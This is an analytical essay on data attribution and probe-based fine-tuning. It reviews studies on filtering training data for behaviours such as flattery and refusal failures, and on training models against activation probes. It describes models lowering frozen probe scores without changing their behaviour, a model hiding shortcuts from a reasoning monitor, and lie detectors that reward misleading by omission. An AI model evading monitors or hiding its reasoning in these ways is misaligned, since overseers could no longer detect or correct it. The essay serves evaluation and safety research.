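A team may use the same prompts to find the training examples responsible for a behaviour and to measure the effect of removing them. Suppose it has 100 prompts that lead a model to flatter users, and by chance 15 of them are about poetry. Training examples about poetry will then get higher attribution scores, and removing them will reduce flattery more on these 100 prompts than on prompts in general.

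The team may also use the final measurement to choose its method or the number of examples to remove. This inflates the result in the same way as picking the best of several models on one test set. With five methods at two removal levels and only 100 yes-or-no prompts, the highest-scoring of ten equally good retrained models could look up to about 8 percentage points better than it is.

Finally, the team may study a behaviour because its tool measures that behaviour well. The result for that behaviour can still be accurate, but it overstates how well the tool works on others. Testing on new prompts doesn't correct this, because the bias comes from which behaviours the team reports.

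Even without leakage, a fall in the behaviour after filtering doesn't show that the tool found the right examples, because training on less data may change the model's behaviour anyway. The natural control is to remove the same number of examples at random and retrain. However, comparing the best of ten models filtered with the tool to a single randomly filtered one favours the tool.

### A test with planted data

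In 2026, Rosser and Lee first tested the loop on data where they knew which examples caused the misbehavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat examples and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. Training on bad advice in one narrow area can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee asked the fine-tuned model eight questions 100 times each, and a language model judged 18.72% of the answers misaligned.

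Each method then chose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove:

| Method | How it chooses | Finance examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | By chance | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | Estimates each example's influence from gradients | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | Compares how training shifted the model's activations on each example and on prompts that elicit the behaviour | 4,058 | 6.14% |
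| Probe | Separates made-up responses that show the behaviour from ones that don't | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | Reads and rates each example | 5,837 | 0% |

Filtering with EK-FAC scores cut misaligned answers by 6.6 points, or about a third, but removing examples at random cut them by 4.8 points. The probe cut them by 16.1 points, so most of its reduction came from choosing the right examples.

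EK-FAC also removed more finance examples than the activation method did, yet the model retrained on its filtered data gave twice as many misaligned answers. Counting correct removals is therefore a poor substitute for retraining and testing the model, although part of the gap in misaligned answers could be chance if each result comes from a single retrained model.

### Seven behaviours in OLMo

Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to OLMo 3, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes the training data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for its OLMo models, so outsiders can change the data and retrain. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version that had not yet been fine-tuned as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on 25,000 example conversations.

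The seven behaviours were using bold and other structured formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 questions and had a language model score the answers against a rubric. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples by each method's ranking and compared the result with random removal.

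On most of the behaviours, no method beat random removal. Filtering clearly reduced only refusal. About 0.2% of the training examples contain "valid" together with words such as "feelings" or "concern", so a filter that removes 10% of the examples could remove all of them. Yet after filtering, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Even deleting the asterisks that mark bold text from every training example did not lower the share of answers that used bold.

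The probe did seem to succeed on ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the original model on every other behaviour too. A team that measured only the target behaviour would have counted the result as a success.

Rosser and Lee do not say whether they kept the prompts used for attribution separate from the 100 evaluation questions. Any overlap would have made the attribution methods look better than random removal, so it hardly matters for the negative results. It could have exaggerated the effect on refusal, but a separate experiment supports that finding. Fine-tuning a model only on coding problems did not make it more likely to refuse, but adding back the quarter of examples that a probe or judge ranked highest for refusal did.

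There could be modest effects despite the negative results. With yes-or-no scoring, a test of 100 questions per model would often fail to detect a difference of less than about 14 percentage points. The rubric's scale, from −5 to 5, may have made somewhat smaller differences detectable.

### Why the planted test was a poor guide

Finding the planted examples was easier than finding the source of a real behaviour, because they made up half the data and each method removed exactly as many examples as Rosser and Lee had planted. A method could also have done well by distinguishing financial advice from general chat, without measuring influence.

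In the planted test, removing the right examples was also certain to prevent misalignment, because the benign examples alone did not produce it. The test could therefore show whether a method finds the responsible examples when removing some set of examples would prevent the behaviour, but most of the OLMo behaviours may have had no such set.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for this. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through small contributions from nearly all the data, or the model may already have learned them in earlier training, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any chat-like fine-tuning brings out.

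Rosser and Lee lean towards the persona explanation. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone, or on reasoning problems alone, brought out every behaviour except refusal, though some were weaker. OLMo's earlier training had already included instruction-following and reasoning examples. Starting the original model's answers with "Okay," also moved its behaviour towards that of the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours closed the gap. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before that training on instructions.

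But the persona explanation doesn't cover everything. Another test cut off a finished model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the original model continue them. The results suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model to validate feelings, even though filtering failed to remove that behaviour. For this behaviour, the effect may be spread across the data.

Rosser and Lee got all of these results from a small version of the real process, using 1% of the original fine-tuning data and training only a small set of added weights. In a separate check, 49% of the resulting model's answers counted as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model. Scores for the seven behaviours therefore partly reflect how often the model acts as an assistant, and filtering might work differently at full scale.

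### Removing a failure to refuse

The best evidence that filtering can work on real data also concerns refusal. It comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) by Goodfire, which sells tools for this kind of work. The paper studies a fault that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training makes the model favour responses like the accepted one.

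Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time if the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

To find the cause, Goodfire took 150 prompts that showed the fault. For each one, it fed the responses from before and after DPO through the earlier model and subtracted the average activations of one from those of the other. The mean of these 150 differences is a direction b, which Goodfire calls a probe although it is not a fitted classifier. Each training pair has a similar difference d, between its accepted and rejected responses. The pair's score is

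b · d / (|b| |d|),

which is high when preferring the accepted response would push the model in the direction of the fault. The top-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

Goodfire measured the results on 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 responses to each. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, more than a language-model judge or a gradient method did, though both of those did better when few pairs were removed. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 78%. Another approach used the rankings to identify four of the 20 language models that had written the training responses. Removing all pairs involving those four cut harmful responses by 84%.

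Goodfire didn't use the 120 prompts to calculate b, but it did use them to choose which layer of the model to read, so they weren't fully held out. It made that choice by testing how well the direction from each of eleven layers steered the model. It also tried four ways of choosing which language models to drop, and the 84% appears to come from the best of them. The choice of layer could hardly explain a cut as large as 63%, but the lead of 84% over the other figures is less certain.

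The 78% from swapping labels is weaker evidence of attribution than the 63% from removing pairs. Removing a pair only takes away its influence, whereas swapping its labels also trains the model to refuse. Swapping the labels on any large set of pairs where compliance was preferred to refusal would probably increase refusals, whether or not those pairs had caused the fault. Goodfire describes a random control for removal but none for swapping.

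The fix may also be narrow, because all 120 prompts share one format and the check with more varied formats used only ten prompts. According to an appendix, both removal and swapping slightly increased excessive refusal, although the main text reports no harm on a test for it.

This is consistent with the OLMo 3 results, where refusal was also the exception. Refusals may be easier to filter because a pair where one response refuses and the other complies directly trains the model on whether to refuse.

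### Predicting what a dataset will teach

In those experiments, the researchers already knew what they wanted to remove. Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to search preference data for lessons that nobody has thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson, 2025) uses them to learn interpretable descriptions of what preference data contains.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) consider that work similar to their own, but they also test whether a large training run produces the predicted changes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs from Ai2. Their method groups SAE features that tend to be active together, then measures how much more often each group is active in accepted responses than in rejected ones. A positive difference predicts that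 DPO will strengthen whatever the group represents. They then compared the model's responses before and after DPO.

The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes across feature groups (R² = 0.9). A version that made separate predictions for different kinds of prompt had an R² of 0.58. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents the research to potential customers, describes the 0.9 as a match with "what the model actually learns".

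Bhalla and colleagues use SAE features to measure both the prediction and the outcome, so a high R² shows only that changes in those features carry over from the data to the model's responses. The verbal labels could still be wrong. Suppose a group of features labelled "religion" really responds to long sentences. If DPO makes sentences longer, the prediction will count as correct even if the model says no more about religion than before. The R² also doesn't reflect any change that the SAE has no feature for.

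Shared errors can raise the figure too. Suppose the predicted and observed changes, measured without error, have a correlation of 0.7 (an R² of 0.49). If the SAE adds the same error to both, with the same variance as the true changes, the correlation rises to 0.85 and the R² to 0.72. Response length might have a similar effect. Bhalla and colleagues note that longer accepted responses would activate more features, so if DPO also lengthens the model's responses, that one change would count as a correct prediction in many groups.

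The test isn't fully circular, because the model could have learned something different from the data and the later responses are new text. But the prompts for those responses came from the training dataset, where one would expect the closest match. Using new prompts or measuring the outcome with another tool would make the test harder. That tool might use features like those of Movva and colleagues, which come from a separate embedding model rather than the model in training.

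### What the split-half check can do

Bhalla and colleagues also look for lessons confined to one part of the dataset. They sort the preference pairs into 512 groups by the content of the responses, ignoring which response won. For each combination of a data group and a feature group, they calculate

difference = average preference inside the data group − average preference outside it.

Here "preference" means how much more the features appear in accepted than in rejected responses. Subtracting the outside average removes dataset-wide patterns, such as accepted responses being longer.

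The 814 feature groups form more than 400,000 combinations, so some differences will be large by chance. The split-half check calculates each difference separately on the odd and even rows and keeps a combination only if the difference has the same sign in both halves. It then ranks the remaining combinations by the smaller of their two differences. Goodfire applies a two-half check by default in its public viewer for the dataset and warns that looser settings bring more noise.

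Matching signs alone are weak evidence, because two random signs agree half the time. The ranking is stricter, because both halves have to show a large difference. But with normally distributed noise and this many combinations, the largest fluke would be only about 8% smaller than if the ranking used all the rows together. The check is better at removing differences that come from a few unusual rows in one half.

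Splitting the dataset by odd and even rows also provides no held-out estimate, because both halves help decide what ranks highest. The split doesn't keep prompts from the same template in the same half either. Chance is probably a minor concern for the strongest patterns in a dataset this large. The bigger concerns are whether the label describes the pattern correctly and whether the model will learn it, which can't be checked using rows from the same dataset.

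### From prediction to repair

Bhalla and colleagues confirmed several predictions without the SAE. The feature groups suggested that the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of harmful responses on standard safety tests rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. Four narrower behaviours that the method flagged also increased. Because the researchers chose these behaviours from the method's output, the results show that some of its warnings are right, but not how many are wrong.

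Repairing the narrow behaviours proved harder than finding them. Bhalla and colleagues tried removing the relevant pairs, and also reward shaping, which adjusts the training signal instead of the data:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | With the best repair | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying an unnamed benchmark | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Writing a crude genre of fan fiction (rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
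| Inventing web links on sensitive topics (number of links) | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praising nonsensical physics questions (rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |

These figures probably overstate the effect a little, because each is the best of several attempts on the same 100 prompts. There was also no random-removal control. The modest improvement in the third row, the only one that Bhalla and colleagues found statistically reliable, came from removing 9,732 pairs with links. For benchmarks and fan fiction, removing the group of prompts the method had flagged left the behaviour slightly *more* common than after ordinary DPO.

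Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these behaviours are linked to broader ones. They also found a much larger set of the same fan fiction in data from an earlier training stage. Both points fit Rosser and Lee's suggestion that later training often brings out what a model has already learned.

Filtering again worked better for refusals. Bhalla and colleagues ranked pairs by how much more strongly the rejected response expressed refusal, then dropped the top 5%. Harmful responses fell from 14.3% to 5.1% in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and from 19.7% to 5.0% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tried only one filter setting on each model, so these results avoid the bias from picking the best of several settings, which affects their figures for smaller models. The lack of a random control also matters less here, because removing a random 5% of the data is unlikely to reduce harmful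 responses this much.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* also reports a test with a planted fault. Bhalla and colleagues altered about 5% of the training data so that the preferred responses kept mentioning goblins, and the model then mentioned them in about half of its responses on one set of tasks. Four kinds of repair substantially reduced these mentions. Goodfire presents the test as proof that its method can both find and fix a known fault. However, the researchers built the goblin direction from examples written to show that trait. The test therefore measures whether they could remove a fault they already knew about, and gives little evidence of whether they would have discovered it.

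### A worked split

Suppose a team wants to reduce flattery in a model that flatters users on 50% of prompts. It writes 800 prompts and keeps those with the same topic or template together when dividing them:

| Set | Prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 200 | Define the behaviour for the probe or attribution method |
| Tuning | 200 | Choose the method and how many examples to remove |
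| Final | 400 | Compare the chosen filter with random removal, once |

The size of the final set depends on the smallest change worth detecting. For a fall from 50% to 40%, with an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

As in tests of steering, sampling more responses to the same prompts can't make up for having too few prompts.

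The formula assumes that each model answers different prompts and that retraining always gives the same result. In practice, all the models can answer the same 400 prompts, which makes the comparison more precise, but retraining adds noise. Suppose two models' answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, and the flattery rate has a standard deviation of 3 points across training runs. With one filtered run and one random run, a 10-point difference would be about 2.0 standard errors, which the team would detect only about half the time. With three runs of each, it would be about 2.9 standard errors, and the team would detect it slightly over 80% of the time.

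During tuning, the team might try three methods at two removal levels, along with one random removal at each level. With only 200 prompts, the team may not pick the best option. That would lower performance somewhat, but it wouldn't bias the final result.

For the final comparison, each random run should remove a different set of examples, matched to the filtered ones for source and length. Without length matching, a probe that tends to select long examples would remove more text than the control. The team should also test each model's general ability, which would have exposed the false success with ethical frameworks.

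If the final rates are 50% without removal, 47% with random removal and 37% with the filter, the filter's choice of examples accounts for 10 points of the 13-point drop. The 95% interval for this effect is about 3 to 17 points.

The plan needs eight retrained models for tuning and six for the final comparison. That may be too many, since Rosser and Lee found that retraining took up most of their time and money even at small scale. A team that can retrain only six models should skip tuning, choose its method and removal level in advance, and use all six for the final comparison.

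## Fine-tuning a model on a probe's score

Developers can train a model directly on a probe's score instead of filtering the data, so that training favours whatever the probe scores as honest or harmless. The main danger is tool overfitting, because the probe's score is now the training target. In the most direct comparison so far, a model learned to score well on a fixed probe with almost no change in its behaviour, but it behaved much better when the researchers kept refitting the probe during training.

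### How the score enters training

A linear probe computes a score z = w · h + b from an activation h, and a positive score means the property is present. To train against the score, the developer adds to the training loss a penalty that grows with z, and lets gradients flow through the probe into the model. The gradient of z with respect to h is w, so every training step pushes activations in the direction that lowers this probe's score fastest.

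A model fine-tuned to lower a probe's score can do so without changing what it writes. Suppose harmful responses score +2 on average, harmless ones score −2, and the probe raises an alarm above zero. If training shifts all activations so that every score falls by 3, the averages become −1 and −5, and the probe misses most harmful responses. Its AUC stays the same because AUC depends only on how the responses rank. To detect this shift, a developer therefore has to check the alarm rate at the old threshold as well as the AUC.

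When the probe's score is used as a reward in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, the probe scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. No gradient passes through the probe. All the responses in a batch come from the same weights, so a uniform shift in activations gives none of them an advantage. Tool overfitting is more likely to come from responses to which the probe wrongly gives good scores, because training makes those responses more common.

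A probe's score can be used as a preference label. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the ones the probe scores best and worst become the accepted and rejected responses for DPO. The loss depends only on their text, so the model learns the probe's mistakes along with its correct judgements. If the probe underestimates how toxic sarcasm is, sarcastic replies will end up among the accepted responses.

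In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) lists as an open question how putting a probe's score in the loss differs from using it as a reward. One commenter on the post expects reinforcement learning to be less likely to break the probe, while another expects it to be worse, because responses that fool one probe may also fool others. A third notes that ordinary reward models already resemble probes, since many of them put a linear layer on a language model's final activations.

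Selecting for a probe-like score can fail even when the model is not trained on it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes an experiment that used SAE features associated with success to choose among a robot-control model's candidate actions. The chosen actions had much higher feature scores than randomly chosen ones, but the robot did not succeed more often with them.

### Three checks and a measure of behaviour

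A developer can examine the finished model with three kinds of probe. The *training probe* is the one whose score the developer used to fine-tune the model. *Held-out probes* measure the same property but never influenced training. *Refitted probes* are new probes fitted to the finished model's activations. In the table below, a probe "works" if it still separates the two kinds of text at its own threshold.

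| Training probe | Held-out probes | Refitted probes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Training has not hidden the property |
| Fails | Works | Works | The model has moved away from one probe |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Activations have shifted in a way that affects similar probes, but the property is still readable |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model no longer represents the property, or represents it in a form these probes cannot read |

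The last pattern is the hardest to interpret, since other research has shown that models can learn to evade monitors of their activations.

Held-out probes are informative only if they differ enough from the training probe. Suppose two linear probes have weight vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of s (1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). If a shift directly against the first probe's weight vector lowers that probe's score by 3, it lowers the second probe's score by 3s. A held-out probe that is nearly identical to the training probe will therefore fail when the training probe does, and its failure adds almost no information.

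None of these patterns shows how the model behaves. A model can represent a request as harmful and then either comply or decline, and a probe may work equally well in both cases. The developer also needs a measure of behaviour that was not used in training, such as human ratings of the responses.

An accident at Google shows why, although it involved written reasoning instead of activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was applied to the model's reasoning text by mistake. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

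### A small test on toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, ran all three probe checks on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without safety training. They had the model reply to toxic online comments and used a separate text classifier to label each reply as toxic or not. They then trained linear probes, each on its own 500 examples, to predict the label from the model's average activation over the reply.

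In one experiment, the probe supplied preference labels. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and DPO trained it to favour the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. A comparison run used the text classifier's scores instead. In the other experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss. They tried both experiments with one probe and with ten:

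| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO with one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO with ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
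| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22–23% of replies were toxic. DPO reduced this share, and toxicity remained easier to detect afterward when probes supplied the preferences than when the classifier did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model trained on a probe's preferences has to keep the features the probe reads, because it can't distinguish good replies from bad ones without them.

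The AUCs may have a simpler explanation, because the text classifier also supplied the toxicity labels used to compute them. Training against the classifier removes the replies it scores as most clearly toxic, and the remaining ones may be borderline cases that would be hard for any probe to separate. The classifier also measured the final toxicity rates, so that measurement was not independent of the model trained on the classifier's scores, or fully independent of the probes trained on its labels.

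Each row comes from one training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts. If the AUCs were calculated from the same 100 replies, the classifier-trained model's AUC of 0.866 is based on only 11 toxic replies and has a standard error of about 0.07. Even the fall in toxicity from 23% to 14% could occur by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of replies were independent.

The penalty experiment is a more direct test of tool overfitting, because gradients passed through the probe. When the penalty used one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Refitted probes reached 0.973, which suggests slight evasion of the training probe. The penalty also reduced toxicity only slightly, by three replies in 100. In a separate comparison, Wehner and Fritz tried four penalty weights and three ways of combining ten probes. Average toxicity was 37% at both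 the lowest weight and a weight a thousand times higher. This is consistent with the model satisfying the probes without becoming less toxic, although toxicity rates alone can't confirm it.

The held-out probes were an easy test because they differed from the training probes only in the examples they were fitted to. Both sets were linear, read the same layer, and used the same dataset and labelling classifier. The probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, so shifting activations along one probe's vector would have changed the score of another probe with a vector of equal length by about a quarter as much. Probes at other layers, or probes fitted to toxic text from elsewhere, would have been a stronger test.

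### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from September, directly compares probes that stay fixed with probes that follow the model. For harmfulness, it uses Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its usual refusals, both of which comply with many harmful requests. For honesty, it uses the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. At each training step, the model writes responses to 16 prompts, and the probes score every token in them. The loss is

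L = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β · KL,

where T is the set of response tokens, hₜ is the activation at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k. A token adds nothing to the first part once every probe gives it a score of −1 or lower, comfortably on the harmless side. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary conversations have moved from the original model's, and β sets how much that counts.

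A frozen probe keeps its weights throughout fine-tuning. The researchers trained an updated probe further after every change to the model, using the same labelled texts but the current model's activations. They also tried a stricter version that replaced the probe at every step with a new one trained from scratch. Each version used either one linear probe or a group of 16 nonlinear probes, any one of which could flag a token.

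For each combination, the table gives a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful the responses to 40 requests were, and the AUC of a linear probe refitted to the finished model.

| Model and probes | Before training | Frozen | Updated | Rebuilt at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one probe | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.88 | 0.06 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.88 |
| Mistral, 16 probes | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.05 / 0.84 |
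| Llama, one probe | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.53 / 0.90 | 0.22 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| Llama, 16 probes | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.05 / 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.86 |

With frozen probes, the probe part of the loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with many harmful requests. Plots of the activations showed the uniform shift described earlier. Scores for harmful and harmless responses fell together until the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary, but the two groups stayed separate. This is a clear case of tool overfitting, and it was easy to detect by refitting the probe.

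Refitting the probe removes the benefit of such a shift. The activations for the labelled harmful and harmless texts shift too, so the refitted boundary moves by the same amount and the probe again classifies the model's responses as harmful. To keep the loss low, the model has to produce responses whose activations resemble those of the harmless texts, and one way to do that is to write harmless responses. Nanda makes a similar argument about training on internals in general. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route, so training against a probe that can be fooled can still change the model's behaviour, provided that this is easier than fooling the probe.

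The probes did not specify what a good response should look like. With updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' responses. In one example, the model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" dish, and a refitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Other responses appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were repetitive or broken text. All of these count as improvements if they get a low harmfulness score, although a user would not want most of them.

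### Auditing the scores

The harmfulness and honesty results are useful to compare in an audit because the researchers chose the finished models differently. Each run produced a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. The researchers kept only checkpoints that retained at least 95% of the original model's performance on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, then picked the one that behaved best.

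For harmfulness, the researchers picked the checkpoint that did best on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, then scored it on 40 prompts from another benchmark, ClearHarm. The scores in the table above come from ClearHarm, so picking the best checkpoint did not inflate them. An average of 40 scores between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most about 0.08, which is far too small to explain the fall from 0.76 to 0.22.

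Comparisons between the updated and rebuilt probes are much less certain. On Llama, rebuilding did better with one probe and updating did better with 16, which looks more like noise than a pattern. The measurement also varies, since the Llama checkpoint that scored 0.22 gets 0.35 on the same 40 prompts elsewhere in the paper.

The researchers measured honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict the beliefs it states when asked plainly. Honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. The paper calls the prompts held-out, and training did not use them. But its appendix shows that the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest MASK score from up to 30 steps and reported that same score. The prompts therefore served as a validation set, and the reported honesty includes some selection leakage.

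The size of the leakage depends on how similar the checkpoints' errors are. With 100 yes-or-no items, a score of 0.63 has a standard error of 0.048, and the best of 30 equally good checkpoints would be about 0.10 too high if their errors were independent. Successive checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts, so a correlation of 0.75 between their scores is more realistic, which halves the inflation. The same calculation for the other probes, with 24 checkpoints for the group of linear ones, gives:

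| Updated probes | Reported honesty | Gain | Possible inflation | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.09 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Group of linear probes | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.20 to 0.24 |

Selection could therefore explain about a third of the single probe's gain, or over half in the worst case, but only 15–30% of the largest gain. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the early checkpoints had improved less and had little chance of being selected. But quoting 0.75 as the method's result involves a further selection, because it is the best result from four kinds of probe.

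Honesty very likely improved with the two groups of probes. The evidence for the single probe is weaker, since the difference between two scores on 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 0.07. MASK has more than 100 prompts, so scoring each chosen checkpoint once on unused ones would settle whether honesty improved and take little compute. Alternatively, the training step could be fixed in advance, for example as the last one, and its score reported without any new data.

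The rule about retaining 95% of performance has a similar weakness. The three tests contain 485 questions in all, and chance error on them is as much as 5% of the original score, so a checkpoint that had really lost 8% could pass. The reported performance also comes from the same questions used to decide which checkpoints qualified.

To test whether the properties were still detectable, the researchers refitted a probe at every layer of the finished model and reported the highest AUC. With 250 test texts in each class, an AUC of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.016. Mistral and Llama each have 32 layers, so taking the maximum would inflate the AUC by about 0.03 if the layers' errors were independent. But neighbouring layers carry much the same information, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the inflation would be about 0.01. The original model's AUC is also a maximum over layers,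 so most of the inflation cancels in the comparison. Choosing the best layer therefore hardly affects the conclusion that the properties remained detectable.

A maximum over layers only shows that a probe works somewhere in the model. In the harmfulness runs, the loss came from probes at a single layer, and a monitor built for that layer could get worse while another layer kept the reported maximum high. However, the researchers also plotted the AUC at every layer, and it stayed high at almost all of them.

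The choice of texts matters more. The main test uses existing labelled examples, so it shows that the finished model still represents other people's harmful or dishonest text differently from harmless or honest text, but not that a probe would catch the model's own remaining harmful or dishonest outputs. For honesty, refitted probes had an AUC of 0.98–0.99 on examples from the dataset that supplied their training texts. On MASK, the benchmark used to measure the improvement in honesty, the AUC was 0.73 before fine-tuning and 0.69–0.72 afterwards. Fine-tuning reduced it only slightly, but a probe would have been a poor monitor for MASK-style lies even before fine-tuning.

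### Does refitting do the most harm?

Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, supports research on using model internals in training but was most worried about methods that regularly refit the probe. A model can evade a frozen probe by avoiding only one direction, so developers can probably still detect the property by fitting another probe afterwards. If they keep refitting the probe during training, they penalise any direction that reveals the property, which could eventually produce a model in which no such probe can detect it. Nanda also expected refitting to make the training more effective.

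The September results support him on effectiveness and on what happens after training with a frozen probe. They don't show the harm he feared, since refitted probes did about as well after training with updated probes as after training with frozen ones in all four comparisons. Where the AUC fell, from 0.88 to 0.85 on Mistral and from 0.89 to 0.87 on Llama, it fell just as much with frozen probes. Something about the group of 16 probes may matter more than refitting, though differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are within about two standard errors.

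The test ran for only 50 training steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. A comment under Nanda's post says that refitting the probe and continuing to train will eventually make probing fail, and 50 steps are too few to rule that out. When the researchers rebuilt the probe at every step, harmfulness became harder to detect at some later layers, which hints at such a failure. The maximum AUC over layers does not show this change. A longer run that tracked the AUC at each layer, on the model's own responses, would be a much better test.

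### A probe on a frozen copy

Developers can also keep shifts in activations from affecting the score by having the probe read a separate, frozen copy of the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They work at Goodfire, whose interest in such methods came up earlier.

In the September study, a frozen probe had fixed weights but read activations from the model being trained. Prasad and colleagues fixed both the probe and the model it read. The trained model writes a response, the original model processes the text, and the probe scores the original model's activations. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text.

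The procedure works as follows:

1. One probe marks factual claims in a response, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. The trained model sees a suspect claim and chooses to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Reward probes on the frozen copy score the withdrawal or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The original model also judges whether the text is readable and on topic, so that strange text doesn't earn a high reward.

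Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web to check claims, provided the labels for all the probes. Using Gemini for every reward would have cost about 90 times as much as using the probes.

The headline 58% reduction in false claims is a fair measure of the whole system, but not of what fine-tuning on a probe achieves. Only 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the response more accurate, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. The full system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim and used the reward probes to choose among them. Without any fine-tuning, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when it used the same monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections.

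Gemini judged the final responses by reading their text and searching the web, so the trained model could not have produced the improvement just by shifting its activations. The trained model also made as many factual claims per response as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not improve simply by saying less. But Gemini had also supplied the probes' labels, so any kind of false claim it tends to accept would pass both the probe and the final test. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

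They also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations when choosing among candidate corrections. Success rates were about the same as with the frozen copy, though they tested only one random seed. Goodfire says the approach has kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, a much longer run than the September study's. The two tests still differ, because this method doesn't directly reward the model for changing how it represents false claims.

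### When a lie detector produces honesty

When the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, the remaining danger is that the model being trained learns to write text that the probe scores wrongly. Cundy and Gleave's *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion* (2025) studies the same danger in models trained on a lie detector's outputs. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the outcome in this line of work depends on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

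Suppose a lie that pleases the user earns a reward of 1 if a detector misses it and −1 if the detector catches it, while an honest answer earns 0. If the detector catches 80% of lies, lying earns −0.6 on average, so honesty earns more. But if it catches only 30% of lies that work by leaving something out, those lies earn +0.4 on average, and the most rewarding policy is to mislead by omission.

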